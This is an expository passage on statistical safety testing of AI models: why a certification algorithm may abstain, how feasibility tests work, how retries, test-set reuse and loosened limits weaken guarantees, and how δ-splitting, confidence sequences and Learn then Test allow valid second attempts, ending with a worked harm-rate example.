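A user who receives "no solution found" can stay with the baseline, but many will want to try again. What they should change depends on why the algorithm abstained, which they can't tell from the output alone. If no acceptable solution exists, more data won't help, and they have to change the requirement or allow other kinds of solution. If there were too few data to certify a good candidate, more data will help. If the search picked a poor candidate when a better one was available, they need a better search or a larger margin.

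### Telling the causes apart

The safety test's numbers can partly explain an abstention. Suppose the model that answers customers' questions has a 10% limit on harmful answers and is tested on 1,000 cases with δ = 0.05. If 70 answers are harmful, Hoeffding's bound adds an allowance of 3.9 points to the observed 7%, giving 10.9%, and the algorithm abstains. Because the observed rate is below the limit, the problem may be too little data, and the same rate would pass with about 1,700 cases. If 150 answers are harmful, the company can subtract the allowance instead and conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at least 11.1%, so more test cases will not make this candidate pass. But the company still doesn't know whether a different candidate would have passed.

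To show that the request is impossible, the company needs a lower confidence bound on g that is above 0 for every solution in Θ. An ordinary bound on each solution is enough, although a bound that holds for all solutions at once would also work. Suppose the model has 20 settings and the company tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. If even the least harmful setting gives 139 harmful answers, every lower bound on the rate of harmful answers is above 10%, and the company can conclude with 95% confidence that none of the 20 meets the limit. It does not have to divide δ by 20, because the conclusion can be wrong only if an acceptable setting's own lower bound is above 10%, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the company instead searches the same 20 settings for an acceptable one, it does have to divide δ by 20. With Hoeffding's inequality, a setting then passes only if it gives 45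 or fewer harmful answers, instead of 61.

Covering every solution is the hard part. A neural network has infinitely many possible weight settings, and no practical search is certain to find those with the lowest g. A large network can also fit a sample so closely that some settings cause almost no harm on it, even if every possible network would break the limit in use. The lowest bound is then below 0, so it can't be used to prove that every network breaks the limit. Some requests allow a shortcut. For the employer's two conflicting demands, one estimate of the gap in outcomes covers every possible rule.

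### Testing whether a solution exists

Researchers have studied this question directly for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes only its result. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods for bandits with constraints assume an acceptable action exists, and presents a test of that assumption.

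Suppose a clinic is looking for a safe mix of d drugs. It gives each patient a mix x, which is a list of d doses, and then measures several health scores, each relative to the lowest acceptable value. The average scores are Ax, where A is an unknown table of the drugs' effects. A mix is acceptable if none of its average scores is below 0. The difficulty of the problem depends on

Γ = max over x of min over i of (Ax)ᵢ,

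which is how far the safest mix clears its tightest limit. If Γ is negative, no mix is acceptable. The test repeats four steps:

1. It works out which tables of effects are consistent with the results so far.
2. It takes the most favourable of these tables, gives the next patient the mix that looks safest under it, and notes which score that table predicts will be lowest.
3. It measures that score and adds it to a running total.
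4. It stops when the total is further from zero than noise and the remaining uncertainty could explain. A positive total means that an acceptable mix exists, and a negative one means that none does.

The verdict is wrong with probability at most δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average number of patients is at most of order d²/Γ². Gangrade and colleagues prove that every reliable test needs at least order d/Γ² on some problems. Halving Γ therefore quadruples both bounds. The number of limits matters much less, since it enters only through a logarithm.

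Finding out whether a solution exists usually takes less work than finding the best one, because Γ depends on the safest action, while the best action often lies close to a limit. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of hiring online workers under a quality standard. If there are a few excellent workers, it is quick to confirm that someone can meet the standard. But the most productive team may include workers who only just meet it, and checking them takes much longer. A user who has received NSF could therefore test whether a solution exists before running another full search.

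In simulations with two limits and between two and ten dimensions, the test gave the right answer in every run. Since δ = 0.1 allows some errors, this suggests that the test runs longer than necessary. When an acceptable action existed, stopping as soon as the test could certify one particular action cut the time to about a tenth. This shortcut isn't available when no acceptable action exists. The exact test is also very hard to compute, and the computation for the simplified version grows exponentially with the number of limits.

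The difference between proving and disproving that a solution exists is clearest when trying one option reveals nothing about the others. Finding one good option is enough to prove that a solution exists, but proving that there is none requires evidence against every option. Ruling out 20 equally bad options takes 20 times as much evidence as ruling out one.

Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022), in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification*, give costs for this kind of problem. Their learner samples N options, such as investments, and looks for the one with the highest average reward among those whose variance is within a limit. It keeps a confidence interval for the mean and the variance of each option. It drops an option once the lower bound on its variance is above the limit, and otherwise concentrates on options that could still turn out to be the best acceptable one. If it has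 dropped every option, it reports that the problem is infeasible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verdict is right and takes at most order H·ln(H/δ) steps of one or two samples each. When no option is acceptable,

H = Σ over i of 1/(σᵢ² − σ̄²)²,

where σᵢ² is the variance of option i and σ̄² is the limit. Hou and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat order H·ln(1/δ) on average, so there is little room for improvement.

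Suppose there are ten options and each exceeds the limit by 0.02, so H is 25,000. In the experiments, which looked for the best acceptable option, the learner took between one and three times H·ln(H/δ) steps. If the same range held here, with δ = 0.05, the learner would take between 330,000 and 980,000 steps to report that no option is acceptable. If each option exceeded the limit by only 0.01, it would take between 1.5 and 4.4 million steps. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) analyses the case where each option has several requirements and can be ruled out for failing any one of them.

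These tests can run for ever at the boundary. If the variance of the best acceptable option exactly equals the limit, the confidence interval around it keeps shrinking but still contains the limit, and Hou and colleagues show that their learner will probably never stop. The bounds of Gangrade and colleagues imply that their test runs for ever with probability at least 1 − δ if Γ is exactly 0. Adding a tolerance solves the problem for Hou and colleagues' learner, but to choose it safely the user has to know how far the closest unacceptable rival is from the limit. A user who doesn't know this distance has to set a maximum number of samples and accept "undecided" as a third verdict.

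Both tests also require choosing what to try next, which an algorithm with a fixed set of records can't do. Using them on patients could do harm, because finding out that a treatment is unacceptable may require trying it. The tests suit a company that can test a model's answers before any customer sees them.

### How another attempt weakens the guarantee

Suppose a model's harm rate is just above 10% and the safety test passes such a model 5% of the time, as δ allows. The company tests it on new cases after each abstention and releases it as soon as it passes. The probability that it passes at least once in k tests is

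1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 tests and 51% for 14. Each test kept its own promise, but a company that acts on the first pass needs a promise about the whole series. Training a new model before each test does not help if all of them are just outside the limit. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would pass such models much less often than 5% of the time, so the real risk is lower, but with ten tests its guarantee also weakens from 5% to about 40%.

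If the company adds new cases to the old ones instead of starting again, the chance of wrongly passing a model grows more slowly because successive tests share cases. If it runs a t-test after every 1,000 cases until it has 10,000, a model just outside the limit has about a 17% chance of passing at least once. If the company never stopped testing, a model close enough to the limit would almost certainly pass eventually.

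Reusing the old test cases can be much worse, because developers can learn from them. Suppose a model with a true harm rate of 12% gives 120 harmful answers in 1,000 test cases. The developers read those answers and train the model to decline only those 120 questions. When they run the same test cases again, the model gives no harmful answers and passes, although its harm rate on new questions may still be about 12%. Developers who make more general changes will fit the test cases less closely, but they still lose the guarantee.

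The company could also loosen the limit after seeing the result. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10.5%. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 10%, the t version returns this model about 2% of the time. If the company responds to every abstention by raising the limit to 12%, the model is returned nearly half the time. This breaks the company's promise to release a model with a harm rate above 10% at most 5% of the time.

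After an abstention, the company can still make a weaker claim. If it tested one model once and got an upper bound of 10.9%, it can report with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 10.9%, because the bound is valid whatever limit the company had in mind. Users can then decide whether 10.9% is good enough. This guarantee no longer holds if the company retrains the model to meet the looser limit and tests it on the same cases, or if it reports only that the model passed.

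### Budgeting for several attempts

The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the attempts in advance. With ten planned attempts and δ = 0.05, each test uses 0.005, and the probability that any of them passes an unacceptable candidate is at most 5% in total. Hoeffding's allowance is proportional to √ln(1/δ), so it becomes

√(ln 200/ln 20) = 1.33

times as wide. To bring it back to its old width, each test needs 77% more data. The t bound is tighter to begin with but loses more, since its multiplier rises from 1.64 to 2.58 and each test needs about two and a half times as much data.

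The shares do not have to be equal. A company that expects to succeed early can give the first attempt most of δ. A company that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can give attempt k a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts the company makes. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.0005.

Dividing δ can make it safe to reuse the test cases, but only if the developers learn nothing from a failed test except that it failed. Their next candidate then depends only on how many tests have failed, so the whole list of candidates is fixed before the first test, and dividing δ by its length is enough. If the developers also see how many harmful answers the first test found, their second candidate may depend on that number. With 1,000 cases there are 1,001 possible counts, and so up to 1,001 possible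 second candidates. Allowing for all of them, with half of δ reserved for the second test, widens Hoeffding's allowance from 3.9 points to 7.3. Reporting only NSF therefore keeps the test data usable, but developers who want to know why a candidate failed will probably need to collect new cases.

A confidence sequence lets the user look at the data as often as they like. It consists of a lower and an upper bound for every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true value lies between them at *all* sample sizes. An ordinary confidence bound makes that promise for only one sample size, chosen in advance. Gangrade and colleagues use a bound of this kind from a 2021 paper by Howard and colleagues. For measurements between 0 and 1 and at least three cases, its allowance after n cases is

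√(ln(11·ln n/δ)/n).

The extra ln n inside the logarithm keeps the bound valid however many times the company checks the results, but it makes the allowance larger. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the allowance is 8.6 points, more than twice Hoeffding's 3.9. A model with an observed harm rate of 5% would pass after about 3,000 cases, compared with 600 for a single planned test. The formula is simple but not tight. For a company that wants to check only ten times, dividing δ among the checks gives a much smaller allowance, 5.1 points at 1,000 cases. The sequence is more useful when cases arrive continuously and nobody wants to fix a schedule. It covers one fixed model, so each new candidate needs its own sequence and its own share of δ.

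### Learn then Test

Many second attempts differ from the first only in a setting, such as how readily the model declines a question. The company can then test all the settings in one go. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a general procedure for this:

1. Train the model and list a finite number of settings, without looking at the test data.
2. For each setting, state the null hypothesis that its risk is above the limit α.
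3. Compute a p-value for each setting, which bounds the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis were true. If every case is simply harmful or harmless, the binomial distribution gives it exactly.
4. Pass the p-values to a method that limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of approving even one unacceptable setting, to δ. The Bonferroni method approves a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings.
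5. Return all the approved settings, or abstain if there are none.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting is acceptable, so the user may pick the most useful one, even by comparing them on the same test data. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the highest risk in an empty set as minus infinity, so returning no settings always satisfies the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues achieve the same by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0.

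With 20 settings, 1,000 cases, a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni method with exact p-values approves settings with at most 73 harmful answers. For a single setting, an exact test would allow 84 and Hoeffding's inequality only 61, so using exact p-values raises the number allowed by more than correcting for 20 settings lowers it. The model that gave 40 harmful answers to 800 questions failed when its developers used Hoeffding's inequality to compare 20 cut-offs, but it would have passed with exact p-values. Its exact p-value is below one in a million, and the Bonferroni method requires at most 0.0025.

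Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The user ranks the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and tests them in that order, each at the full δ, until one fails. The procedure approves every setting before the first failure. An error can occur only if the first unacceptable setting in the ranking passes, which happens with probability at most δ, however long the list is. But a bad ranking can stop the procedure too early. If the first setting fails, the procedure returns an empty set, even if the second would have passed. A user who is unsure of the ranking can start from several points in it and divide δ among them.

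Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequence testing certified noticeably better settings than the Bonferroni method in their experiments. Bounds that hold for every setting at once performed poorly, as the researchers had expected, because proving them is a harder problem than the user needs to solve. Another version passes the error budget of each approved setting on to its neighbours. In an image-recognition test with δ = 0.1, it broke the limits in about 10% of trials, which is the rate δ permits, so it was no more cautious than necessary.

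*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) applies the Learn then Test approach to language models that write programs. The method returns a partial program, which describes a set of possible programs, instead of a complete program that may be wrong. It computes a binomial p-value for each configuration and keeps those that pass a Bonferroni, Holm or fixed-sequence test. Holm's method refines Bonferroni's by relaxing the threshold each time a configuration passes.

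Other methods certify how confident a model must be before it answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tests such thresholds on question-answering data. With a limit of 5% on wrong answers, some combinations of model and confidence bound had no passing threshold on some random splits of the data. A somewhat looser limit usually solved the problem. The researchers argue that the procedure had not failed, because the model and its uncertainty scores could not support so strict a limit with the data available. This leaves open whether the scores or the amount of data was the problem, so a better uncertainty score or more data might have produced a passing threshold.

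Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show why the correction for many thresholds matters. They construct an exact example in which an earlier method breaks the error limit by picking the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on the sample. Their method tries to certify a threshold from a list, dividing δ by the list's length, and abstains if none passes. If one does, the method uses separate data to look for a slightly more permissive threshold nearby.

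The first step certifies the error rate and the number of answers together, by requiring that

Pr(answers wrongly) − α × Pr(answers)

be negative. If α is 10% and the model answers only 2% of questions, this quantity can't fall below −0.002, even if every answer is right. A very cautious threshold can therefore fail for lack of evidence. Wang and colleagues stress that the lack of a certificate does not show that a model is unsafe.

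### A second attempt at the 10% limit

Suppose the company wants its model to answer all questions if possible, with a harm rate of at most 10% and δ = 0.05, and counts a declined question as harmless. The following plan gives the company a valid second attempt.

1. **Before the first test**, the company decides that it will make at most two attempts and gives each a δ of 0.025. It also decides to use an exact binomial test.

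2. **The first test** uses 1,000 cases, and the model passes if at most 81 answers are harmful. It gives 90 harmful answers, so the company abstains and keeps its current model.

3. **The diagnosis** starts from the observed rate of 9%. If that is the true rate, the model is acceptable but has a margin of only one point, and certifying it with a 95% chance of success would take about 11,200 cases. The request is not impossible, because a model that declines every question meets the limit. The company therefore decides to look for a candidate with a larger margin. It can study the 1,000 old cases as closely as it likes, since it will not use them in another safety test.

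4. **The new list** contains four settings, in which the model declines the 30%, 20%, 10% or 0% of questions it is least confident about. The company fixes the cut-offs on old data and ranks the settings from the most cautious to the least.

5. **The second test** uses 2,000 new cases. That number gives a setting with a true harm rate of 8% about an 87% chance of passing its own test. The company applies fixed sequence testing at the remaining δ of 0.025, which approves a setting if it gives at most 173 harmful answers and all the more cautious settings have passed.

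| Questions declined | Harmful answers in 2,000 cases | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | Below 0.001 | Approved |
| 20% | 130 | Below 0.001 | Approved |
| 10% | 168 | 0.008 | Approved |
| 0% | 178 | 0.05 | Not approved |

6. **The company releases** the version that declines 10% of questions, because it is the most useful of the three approved settings. Over both attempts, the probability of releasing a model above the limit was at most 5%.

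If the company had used the whole 5% on the first test, it could still have run the second with another 5%, but it would have had to report a combined error probability of up to 10%. If no setting had passed the second test, the plan would have required the company to stop. It could then have started again with new data and a new δ, as long as it added the new δ to the 5% it had already used.
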